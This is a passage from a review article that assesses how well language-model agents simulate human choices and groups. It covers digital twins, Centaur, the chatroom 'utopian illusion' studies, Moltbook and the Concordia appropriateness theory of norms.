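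The lottery result seems to contradict Psych-201, where post-trained models did worse in every domain, including risky choice. Different scoring methods may explain part of the discrepancy. A correlation stays the same if a model stretches all its probabilities away from the middle, while the negative log-likelihood penalises the extra certainty. Another possible reason is that Psych-201's transcripts include each person's earlier choices, even in solitary gambling tasks. A researcher might reasonably use an assistant to rank lotteries by popularity, but perhaps not to estimate realistic probabilities.

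Base models are also harder to use. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their fixed answer format with looser prompts, base models assigned less than a tenth of their probability to valid answers, down from about nine-tenths.

### Describing the participant

If an assistant's default behaviour is too generic, a persona prompt might correct it. Binz and colleagues tested this by preceding each transcript with a short interview that asked for details such as the participant's age and included their real answers. Where the data allowed, the interview also covered gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

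The interviews made almost no difference to predictions of individual behaviour. Their effect ranged from *d* = −0.02 (slightly harmful) to *d* = 0.02 (slightly helpful). This was true for both base models and assistants, and also in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing that a participant was nine years old should have been useful.

This is a hard test of whether a persona helps, because the transcript already contains so much about the person. By the fortieth choice in a gambling task, the transcript includes the previous 39, which are probably a better guide to the player's habits than nationality or education. A persona might matter more at the start of a session, or when a model has to act as someone whose choices it has no record of. Still, the result shows that a few facts about a person add little to a record of their recent choices.

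### Digital twins

Some researchers and companies give the model much more information about a person to create what they call a digital twin, a language model that is supposed to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found such twins inadequate. Gupta (2026) reported on the study for Science News that September in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

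Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a news article or apply for a certain job. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and answered the new questions as that person.

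Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If Ann answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
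| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra answers hardly improved accuracy, but they did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins' answers rank people in the right order. Suppose Ann answers 3 and Ben answers 5. A model given only their demographics might predict 4 for both, which is off by one point each time. A model given their full records might predict 4 for Ann and 6 for Ben, which is still off by one point each time but correctly places Ben above Ann. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help, and the best version of the twins reached only 0.23.

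The twins' errors resemble those of both designs that the critics complain about, the assistant and the rational actor. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and their answers tracked people's less closely on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. They also knew too much and reasoned too well, and tended to have perfect knowledge on factual questions such as those about fees and surcharges. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

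One result suggests that some of the twins' apparent successes are recall of known experiments. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one. Testing a twin only on classic experiments could therefore overstate how closely it matches human behaviour.

### Two-hour interviews

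*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from long interviews. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories and asking follow-up questions. A language model then used each person's transcript to predict their personality scores, their choices in five economic games played for real money, and their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

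According to Peng and colleagues, the study's first version reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the survey. This means the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of information:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in games (0 to 1) |
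|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The sample's most common or average response | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interviews clearly helped with the survey, but relative accuracy makes all the simulations look better than they are. On that measure, the interview simulations now score 87 per cent (69.4 divided by 79.5), while predicting the most common answer for everybody would score 75 per cent.

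These results conflict less with the others than they first appear to. Demographics and short self-descriptions predicted answers hardly better than always guessing the most common one, which fits the null result for personas in Psych-201. The results disagree more with those of Peng and colleagues, whose twins were also based on a great deal of information. But those twins had to respond to new studies on subjects such as luxury goods and hiring algorithms, while Park and colleagues asked about religion, family and politics, which had often come up in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped closely with the interviews, but they estimated that the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The two teams also used different models and measures of accuracy.

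The games, which matter more for the critique, included the dictator game, a public-goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. The interviews didn't help here, and none of the simulations predicted an individual's choices better than the sample average did. With or without the interviews, the simulations favoured the choice that earned the most money more than people did. A two-hour conversation with Ben may reveal what he thinks about religion but not how much of $10 he would give away. People's past behaviour does predict these choices well, since their first and second rounds of play had a correlation of 0.90.

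Training on other people's choices reduced the average error in the games to 0.24. The trained model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, much like the model in the first section that predicts "pays" for everybody. Before Park and colleagues trained the model, its simulated players were too selfish and leaned towards the highest earnings. After training, they contributed more than real people did.

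### Assuming that people are rational

These errors match an earlier finding in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which compared models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions. Some prompts asked a model to act as a person would, and others asked it to predict what a person would choose.

In both cases, the models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's answers were. This theory is the maximiser's rule with prize money in place of utility. Suppose Ben can have $50 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $110. The gamble is worth $55 on average, so according to the theory he will gamble, but many people would take the $50.

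People make a similar mistake about each other. When Liu and colleagues had models infer things about a person from that person's decisions, the models' inferences correlated highly with people's. The researchers conclude that the models have learned how people expect others to behave, which differs from how people do behave. Such a model might predict Ann's guess about Ben quite well and still be wrong about Ben. It would help simulate what Ann expects in a negotiation, but the simulation would also look plausible to people who share her mistaken expectation.

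Whether a model seems too rational depends partly on what it has to predict. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. The larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on questions about beliefs.

### Centaur, trained on human choices

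All these problems might come from the aims of assistant training rather than from further training in general. Binz and colleagues tested this with Centaur, a Llama model that some of them had trained on people's choices in the 160 experiments of Psych-101. On Psych-201 experiments that Centaur had not seen, this training improved its predictions by a *d* of 0.28, twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true improvement could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5.

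This supports the narrower critique of assistants. Further training made Centaur more like people because it rewarded the model for matching them. The same was true of UserLM-8b, which learned from users' messages.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented Centaur as a foundation model of human cognition. Critics dispute that description, and some also doubt that Centaur can stand in for a participant. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole session of choices. In Psych-201, even after a wrong prediction, the model sees the person's actual choice before predicting the next one, whereas a simulated participant has only its own earlier choices as context.

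A simple rule can predict a person's next choice well but fail to behave like that person when it plays by itself. Suppose one option pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these rates swap after 50 rounds. A person chooses the first option for 55 rounds and the second for the next 45. "Repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the person's 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch, but it never switches when it plays by itself.

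Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task of this kind against choices generated by a simple learning model. Centaur predicted those choices better than the ordinary Llama model did. When it played by itself, it adapted less well than Llama after the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model but didn't reproduce this pattern. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, it both predicted and played worse than a specialised model.

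Centaur passed one such test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which is otherwise critical of the model, notes that Centaur's developers also let it play by itself in a task that measures how far people plan ahead. It reproduced the mix found among humans, some of whom plan, some of whom mostly repeat what was rewarded, and some of whom fall in between. Three failures and one success are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

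Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind, however well it predicts behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that people can hold only three or four items in mind at once, while Centaur has no comparable limit and forgets nothing within its context. These objections are serious for a theory of cognition, but matter less to someone who only wants a realistic simulated participant. Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator can be useful without revealing how people think, as long as it behaves like a person.

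Their own objection is the more damaging one for social simulation, even though none of their three tasks involved another person. A simulated group has no human record to correct it after each choice, and the agents respond to each other's mistakes.

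## Groups of language-model agents compared with groups of people

A seemingly harmless error in one simulated person can grow when many of them interact. If one agent writes a little more warmly than a person would, the next agent has a warmer message to answer, and the whole group's tone may drift. A group can also match people's overall behaviour even when its members don't act as people would. In the networked prisoner's dilemma, agents roughly reproduced people's overall cooperation but responded to their neighbours differently. Tests of single agents can't show which of these will happen.

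### Smallville

Many simulated societies build on a method that Park, Morris and colleagues introduced in *Generative Agents* (2023). They placed 25 agents in a cartoon town, Smallville, and ran all of them on ChatGPT. Each agent had a one-paragraph description of its job and relationships.

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so the software kept a written log of everything each agent experienced. When an agent had to act, the software gave the model the log entries that scored highest for relevance, recency and importance. The model also drew broader conclusions from the log, a step the researchers call reflection. For instance, it might turn three entries about Ben avoiding a bill into "Ben is careful with money". The model used these conclusions to plan the agent's day, and could change the plan when something unexpected happened.

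The researchers told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, agents passed on the invitation, asked each other on dates to the party and turned up together at the right time.

The researchers interviewed the agents and had people rank the answers by how believable they were. Memory, reflection and planning each made the answers more believable. This doesn't show that the town was accurate, because nobody compared it with a real one. Park, Morris and their co-authors compare the agents to Disney characters, which only have to seem alive. The agents also embellished their memories, and the language model sometimes made them speak too formally.

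Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that researchers too often treat a plausible transcript as evidence of realism. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *Is this the real life?* that models simulated social interactions better in an unrealistic set-up, where one model wrote every speaker's lines, than in a more realistic one, where each agent knew things the others didn't.

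### The Utopian illusion

Bian, Han and colleagues compared simulated conversations with human ones in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025). They tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families in text chatrooms. Each agent received a character, a topic and the conversation so far. The agents took turns in a fixed order, and each could write two or three sentences or stay silent.

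The researchers used 50 topics, 30 of them debate questions such as whether national security requires government surveillance. The model invented some of the characters, and people wrote the others. With groups of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 agents, this produced 500 conversations per model. The researchers also ran 400 conversations with Llama 3.1 in groups of 12 to 32 agents, bringing the total across all models to 4,400.

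The human conversation data came from two collections of chats between paid online workers. In one, pairs discussed articles they had read, and in the other they got to know each other while playing assigned characters. The data on jobs came from the International Labour Organization's estimates of world employment in 2023.

| Measure | Simulations compared with people |
|---|---|
| Jobs of invented characters | 27–62% professionals (world: 10.4%); 0.7–6.4% farm, fishery and elementary workers (world: 40.2%) |
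| Similarity of each message to the one before | Higher for every model |
| Persistence of early keywords | Higher for most models |
| Positive tone | Higher, except for o3 against one of the human collections |
| Types of words | Less disagreement and negation; fewer social, emotional and informal words; more about reasoning and achievement |

The prompt specified ordinary characters that followed "real social distribution patterns", so the models failed to follow an instruction. But world employment is a demanding standard, because a model answering in English may have been describing a rich country, where few people farm. The jobs also didn't result from interaction, because the model chose them before anyone spoke.

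To measure similarity, the researchers turned each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how close the lists for neighbouring messages were in direction. To measure persistence, they averaged a keyword's importance across all messages. If "park" has an importance of 0.5 in 15 of 30 messages, it scores 0.25. If it has that importance in only three messages, it scores 0.05.

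The differences in similarity and tone were statistically significant (p < .0001). However, with 178,824 simulated messages and 319,816 human ones, even a tiny difference would be significant, so the p-values don't show whether a reader would notice the differences.

The choice of topics may also exaggerate the gap in similarity, because most of the simulated topics were debates, which had the most similar messages, while the people were mostly chatting. It makes the agents' lack of disagreement more striking, since a debate should produce more disagreement than a friendly chat. The prompt may have helped keep the agents on topic, because it repeated the topic at every turn and included an instruction to stay silent rather than say anything irrelevant.

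Bian and colleagues conclude that the models show people as they would like to behave, and compare this to social desirability bias, the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. They warn that a simulation of panic buying might show everyone calmly discussing the shortage.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, had a less positive tone than the other six, and o3's tone was the closest to people's. Early topics also faded sooner with the two reasoning models. But reasoning training made models less like people in the economic games and in Psych-201, so whether it makes models more like people seems to depend on whether researchers measure tone or choices.

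### Do larger groups agree more?

The tests with up to 32 agents come closest to showing an effect of the group itself. As groups grew beyond four agents, different agents' messages became more alike, and beyond five the tone became steadily more positive. Bian and colleagues suggest that agents reinforce one another's politeness. They contrast this with human groups, where more members often bring more varied views.

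The researchers had no human groups for comparison, however, because all their human conversations involved two people. Larger groups of agents also held longer conversations. Groups of up to five stopped after 30 messages, while a group of 32 could continue for 150. Messages became more alike as a conversation went on, even within the first 30, so some of the apparent effect of group size could come from length. Running every group for the same number of messages would help separate the two effects, though each member of a large group would then speak only once or twice.

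### An argument over a jersey

Assistants don't always sound too pleasant. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, studied a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a jersey bought online for a sick nephew. They argue about a refund, a bad review and an apology. The researchers used 248 conversations between people and simulated 250 with each of four models, giving the agents personality profiles and priorities that matched the spread among the human participants.

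A separate program rated the anger in each message. The researchers also classified the speakers' strategies, such as appealing to shared interests, insisting on rights or using threats, and measured how far each model's mix of strategies was from people's, with 0 meaning no gap.

| | Anger score | Gap in strategy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.125 |
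| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.018 |

All four models expressed more anger than people did. Claude expressed more than twice as much, yet it almost never walked away from a dispute, and its mix of strategies was the closest to people's. Gemini's agents walked away from 53 per cent of their disputes.

One possible explanation is that the models overact. The scenario gives both sides a grievance, and a model that follows instructions well may express it in every message, while a person gets bored or gives up. The human participants were also playing a role, so they may have been less angry than people arguing about their own money.

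These results do not fit the simple claim that assistants are too nice to simulate conflict. But the pairs the models simulated varied less than the human pairs, some of which stayed calm while others became furious.

### Moltbook

Chatrooms and staged disputes are small and last only minutes. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 and provided a much larger test. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while their owners watch. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some appeared to found a religion, "Crustafarianism", and others posted manifestos against humanity.

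Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, investigated how much of this came from people. Many agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but an owner can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated how irregularly each agent posted:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous. Another 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear.

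Li traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four began with irregular accounts, one followed a suggestion built into the platform, and one had mixed origins.

Irregular posting can have other causes, such as unreliable hosting. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts also didn't match the timing. The best support for Li's method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, as one would expect if their owners were paying closer attention.

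Even an agent with perfectly regular timing is subject to human influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media reported that people could post directly as any agent. Moltbook therefore can't show what agents would do if people left them alone. A human-looking pattern could come from the owners, and thousands of similar posts could come from one person's instructions.

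Routine behaviour on the site is better evidence than the famous posts, since owners have less reason to stage it. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of their communities and objected when others broke them. These objections resemble the enforcement of norms, which critics say agents lack. Hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies, but unlike people, the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped responding. They moved further from their stated characters as they interacted more.

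*Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued or returned one another's attention. Online communities of people commonly receive newcomers less warmly than regulars, but Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, found little sign of this pattern in more than a million posts by 103,408 agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that the network as a whole has some features of human networks, such as short chains of contacts between agents, but may lack sustained exchange.

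The platform may explain some of this. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. An agent that runs every few hours and reads the newest posts may never see a reply to its own comment, even if its model would have answered it. Li and Tao argue that schedules and rules about who sees what can determine how a simulated society behaves, so researchers shouldn't attribute every result to the agents.

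### The same average, a different outcome

Kwon and colleagues' simulated pairs varied less than the human pairs. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* describes this as a general problem in which a language model acts as an "average persona" and leaves out people with unusual views or habits.

Whether this matters depends on how people influence one another. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. If *nₜ* people have joined so far, then at the next step

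*nₜ₊₁* = the number of people whose threshold is *nₜ* or lower

Here are three towns of ten people:

| Thresholds | Average threshold | Final size of the protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 4.5 | 1 |

In the first town, one person will protest alone, then the person with a threshold of 1 will join, and so on until everyone is protesting. In the second town, nobody will go first, although the average opinion is the same. A simulation that reproduced the average but not the spread would predict calm in a town that was about to have a protest. It could also overestimate unrest, because if five outsiders started a protest in the second town, all ten residents would join at once.

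The third town has nearly as much spread as the first (a standard deviation of 2.6 compared with 2.9), but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the protest stops at one person. A simulation with the right average and roughly the right spread can therefore still predict the wrong outcome.

The paper reviewed 21 studies that used language models as simulated people. Fourteen compared their results with human data. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found less variety among the agents than among people. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose the others much less often.

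Some questions can be studied without a varied population. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, neighbourhoods divide even when every resident follows the same rule. The paper therefore recommends that researchers whose simulations match people's average behaviour but not its variation study only broad patterns, not exact proportions or individual histories.

### Groups that resemble human ones

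He, Wallis, Gvirtz and Rathje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots. Over time, the chatbots formed communities around a shared language and, among the 17,746 that mostly used English, around similar posts. People also tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily.

This shows that chatbots can produce a familiar group pattern, but it is a fairly easy test. Bots that respond to text in their own language will form language communities whether or not they resemble people in any other way. (He's affiliation is with a company named Artificial Societies.)

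Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) provide stronger evidence that interaction can create something new. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, which presents their work as part of the case for optimism, reports that their groups of language models developed shared conventions and collective biases without anyone programming them to. Tests of single models would miss a shared convention because it requires more than one agent. But agents can settle on a different convention from the one people use, as the self-play cooks in Overcooked did.

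Other researchers question whether lifelike agents are useful at all. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue that a model should simplify society enough to explain it. They use the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads:

*f*(*t*) = (*p* + *q* · *F*(*t*)) · (1 − *F*(*t*))

Here *F* is the share of people who have already adopted the product and *f* is the share who adopt it next. The influence of advertising is *p* and the influence of other people is *q*. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, 1 per cent of people adopt the product in the first year. Once half have it, the figure is (0.01 + 0.075) × 0.5, or 4.25 per cent a year. A researcher can calculate that imitation accounts for 3.75 percentage points of this.

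Zeng and his co-authors then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents, including an enthusiast named Novy and a traditionalist named Stony. If one step represents a year, one conversation has to represent a year of conversations. Without instructions, the agents may chat about the weather, but if the researcher tells them to discuss only the product, the conversation is no longer natural. The researcher could add a rule that agents buy after seeing six advertisements, but then the conversations serve no purpose. If sales rise, the researcher will find it hard to tell what caused the increase.

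This objection would still apply if the agents were perfect copies of people, so more human data wouldn't answer it. The objection matters much less for forecasting or for rehearsing a difficult conversation, where a realistic result can be useful without an explanation. Zeng and his co-authors themselves want to direct language models towards purposes that suit the models better.

### Assistant training or language models in general?

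Some of these failures probably begin before assistant training, which critics blame for many of them. Bian and colleagues counted job titles in a large collection of digitised books. Professionals made up 52.2 per cent of the mentions, and farm, fishery and elementary workers only 1.7 per cent. A base model trained on such books would probably also generate too many professionals.

The evidence that assistant training is responsible is stronger for the positive tone. In two collections of human and machine ratings that developers use for post-training, higher-scoring answers were more positive than lower-scoring ones and stayed closer to the prompt, which might encourage repetition. DeepSeek's reasoning model was less positive than its chat model, which suggests that the kind of post-training matters. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

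The cause of the low variety is less clear. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* attributes it to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting common expressions. This explanation is incomplete at best, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the full distribution of what people write, including uncommon expressions. Psych-201 suggests that post-training makes predictions of individual choices worse, but it doesn't test what happens when models talk to each other.

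*Form Without Function* compared behaviour on Moltbook before and after the platform changed its instructions. The number of posts and the amount of spam changed, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not, so the paper attributes the tone and vocabulary to the models. But the comparison can't show whether they come from pretraining or post-training.

A direct test would be to run the same chatroom with a base model and with its post-trained version. Neither Bian and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues did this, and no other published study of group conversation appears to have either. The test is possible because developers have released base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. The main difficulty is that base models are bad at following a format, as Shapira and colleagues found. In a chatroom, a base model might well write the other participants' messages too.

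## Concordia and the appropriateness theory: a proposed alternative

A base model might make a simulated group more realistic, but so might different instructions. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that a simulated person should ask what is appropriate instead of which action has the highest payoff. They want to drop maximisation, whereas Fehr and Schmidt kept it and changed what people maximise. Leibo's group published a long account of their theory in 2024 and a revised one in March 2026.

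### Two ways to decide

The theory contrasts two sets of questions that a person might work through before acting.

| Rational choice | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each of them? | What kind of person am I? |
| Which has the highest expected value? | What does someone like me do here? |

The questions on the right come from March and Olsen. They are meant to describe what information people use and in what order. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that people literally talk to themselves like this.

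At the restaurant, the rational-choice questions require Ben to put a value on future dinners with Ann and estimate the risk of losing them. With the appropriateness questions, Ben notices that he is out with an old friend who paid last time, recalls that he likes to keep things even, and pays. He can do this without putting a value on the friendship, as long as he knows what people like him do at dinners like this. The theory assumes that he has absorbed this knowledge from his culture, much as a language model absorbs patterns from text, so a language model can stand in for it.

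The agents in this theory have already learned a culture's conventions when the simulation begins, unlike a self-play agent such as DORA. Leibo and his co-authors acknowledge that the theory therefore explains less about how culture began or how children acquire it.

### From observation to action

At each step *t*, an agent receives an observation *oₜ*, which is a piece of text. It then adds more pieces of text, *z₁* to *zₙ*, one at a time. Some of them are answers that a language model *p* gives to a question about everything so far:

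*zₖ* ~ *p*( · | question *k*, *oₜ*, *z₁*, …, *zₖ₋₁*)

The symbol ~ means that the model picks an answer at random, with likelier answers coming up more often. Other pieces come from the agent's memory, a collection of written records. The agent turns the text so far into a query and retrieves the record most similar to it. Finally, the model answers a question about what the agent does next, and that answer is the action:

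*aₜ* ~ *p*( · | "What does the agent do next?", *oₜ*, *z₁*, …, *zₙ*)

The agent then stores the whole sequence in memory, so this decision can influence later ones. No step calculates a payoff.

Leibo and colleagues use the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her memory contains two relevant facts, that she is hungry and that she likes apples, so the model will probably have her eat the apple. Adding a sentence can change this:

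| Added text | Effect |
|---|---|
| Alice's friend Bob has just asked her to save him the apple | She probably eats the banana |
| Eating apples is forbidden | She becomes less likely to eat the apple, probably by more than after Bob's request |
| Alice will have a feast in an hour | She becomes more likely to eat nothing |

Bob's request matters only at this table, while the prohibition would matter in many situations that involve apples. If there were a plate on the table instead of a banana, Alice wouldn't need a memory to know not to eat it, because the language model has already learned that people don't eat plates.

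An economist could get similar results by assuming that Alice loses some utility when she disappoints Bob and more when she breaks a rule. But the economist would have to choose both amounts, whereas here the effect of each sentence depends on what the language model learned in training.

Concordia, the simulation library that Vezhnevets and colleagues built, implements this procedure. Each question is a separate component. Researchers choose the components and decide which answers feed into which later questions, and the software combines the answers into the final prompt. A "game master" works out what happens when the agents act and gives each of them its next observation. Concordia also keeps exact records of quantities such as money, which a language model might otherwise lose track of.

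### Five facts about norms

In this theory, a convention is behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A researcher can edit an agent's memory to test whether it follows precedent. Suppose an agent named Ben remembers ten dinners at which friends took turns to pay. If the researcher changes three of those memories so that the friends split the bill, Ben should become more likely to suggest splitting it. Changing six should have a larger effect.

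A norm also requires sanctions that themselves follow a convention that holds among strangers. Ann and Ben's habit of taking turns is therefore a convention between them, not a norm. The theory is mainly about how strangers treat each other, and Leibo and colleagues accept that theories of repeated games may be especially useful for friends and families.

Sanctions work partly by informing other people. If Ann tells Ben that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister loses nothing, but Ben learns what people expect of prime ministers. A payoff maximiser would care about Ann's remark only if it helped predict a gain or loss.

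The theory sets out to explain five facts:

| Fact | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | Loud talk is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema | The situation and the person's role are part of the text that the model continues |
| Their content is often arbitrary | Mourners in some countries wear black | People repeat what has precedent, whatever it is |
| People usually follow them automatically | People lower their voices indoors without thinking | A familiar situation needs only a short chain of text before the action |
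| They can change quickly | Smoking in public became unacceptable | Each person who changes sets a precedent for others |
| People enforce them with sanctions | People frown, gossip or exclude someone | The theory defines norms by their sanctions |

Some of these explanations are stronger than others. The last is true by definition. The explanation of arbitrary norms is mostly that the theory places few limits on what a norm can require. Game theorists can explain arbitrary norms too, since driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. Leibo and colleagues accept that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts, so they argue for their own theory on the grounds that it is simpler.

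### Learned preferences and learned rationality

Rational-choice models start with a person's preferences, whereas in the appropriateness theory preferences form as the person acts and remembers. Alice might remember concerts she went to with friends and conclude that she is the kind of person who likes rock music, which influences what she does next. If she later comes to prefer electronic music, her new memories and context explain the change. An economist who inferred a single fixed utility function from her earlier choices could not explain it.

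However, in the fruit example, Leibo and colleagues wrote Alice's liking for apples into her memory. A modeller still has to supply some preferences to start a simulation, although in sentences instead of numbers.

In the theory, rational choice is a norm that people learn in particular communities. Economists learn to compare expected values, and journals may reject a paper that breaks the rules of expected utility theory. A manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may face criticism. When people in these settings ask what someone like them does, the answer is to list the options and pick the best.

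Leibo and his co-authors cite a 2021 study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania as evidence that skilled behaviour doesn't require this kind of calculation. The makers produce effective hunting bows, but they didn't know some of the design trade-offs, and most justified their choices with statements like "it is the Hadza way". An economist could reply that generations of trial and error optimised the design. The example shows that individuals can do well without calculating, but it doesn't rule out maximisation as the explanation for the bows' quality.

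Incentives influence an agent through its context. If that context includes the goal of maximising quarterly profits, the language model will suggest profitable actions, because business texts usually continue that way.

### A test against two human experiments

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used Concordia and GPT-4o to simulate two experiments originally run on people. (Cross also co-wrote the 2026 theory paper.) They started with a simple agent that summarised what it had seen and the situation it was in, and added components when its behaviour didn't match people's. They counted an effect as a match if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human one, whatever its size.

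In the first experiment, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, one player has $10 and shares none of it with a second. A third player, who has lost nothing, can pay $2 to punish the first by taking away $6. A fourth player then decides how much money to send to the third. The amount triples, and the third player chooses how much to return. People sent more to players who had punished, and those players returned more.

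The simplest agents punished selfishness every time, much as GPT-4o did on behalf of strangers in Li and Shirado's study. Cross and colleagues then gave the agents personas, such as an altruistic charity director and a ruthless executive, and some agents stopped punishing. But the agents sending money still treated punishers and non-punishers alike until a further component asked what kind of person they were dealing with. With both components, the results were:

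| Share of the available money | People: average (standard deviation) | Agents: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% (37) | 50% (13) |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45% (38) | 41% (16) |
| Returned by punishers | 45% (22) | 55% (9) |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% (26) | 45% (11) |

Punishing increased the amount sent by 9 percentage points among the agents, compared with 16 among people. The agents also varied much less than people did. The link between punishing and returning money may have come from the personas, because the prompts included each agent's "cooperation tendency" and a cooperative agent would naturally do both. The result shows that GPT-4o can play a character consistently, but it doesn't explain why people who punish also tend to be trustworthy.

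The second experiment, by Feinberg and colleagues (2014), was a public-goods game for groups of four. Each player received 10 points a round, and the game doubled the contributions and split them equally. Players changed groups after every round. In one version, they could send gossip about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone from a round, in which case that player earned nothing. The table shows average contributions over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points:

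| | Basic game | With gossip | With gossip and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Agents with personas and questions about others | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| The same, plus a question about emotions | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| The same, plus a question about maximising earnings | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |

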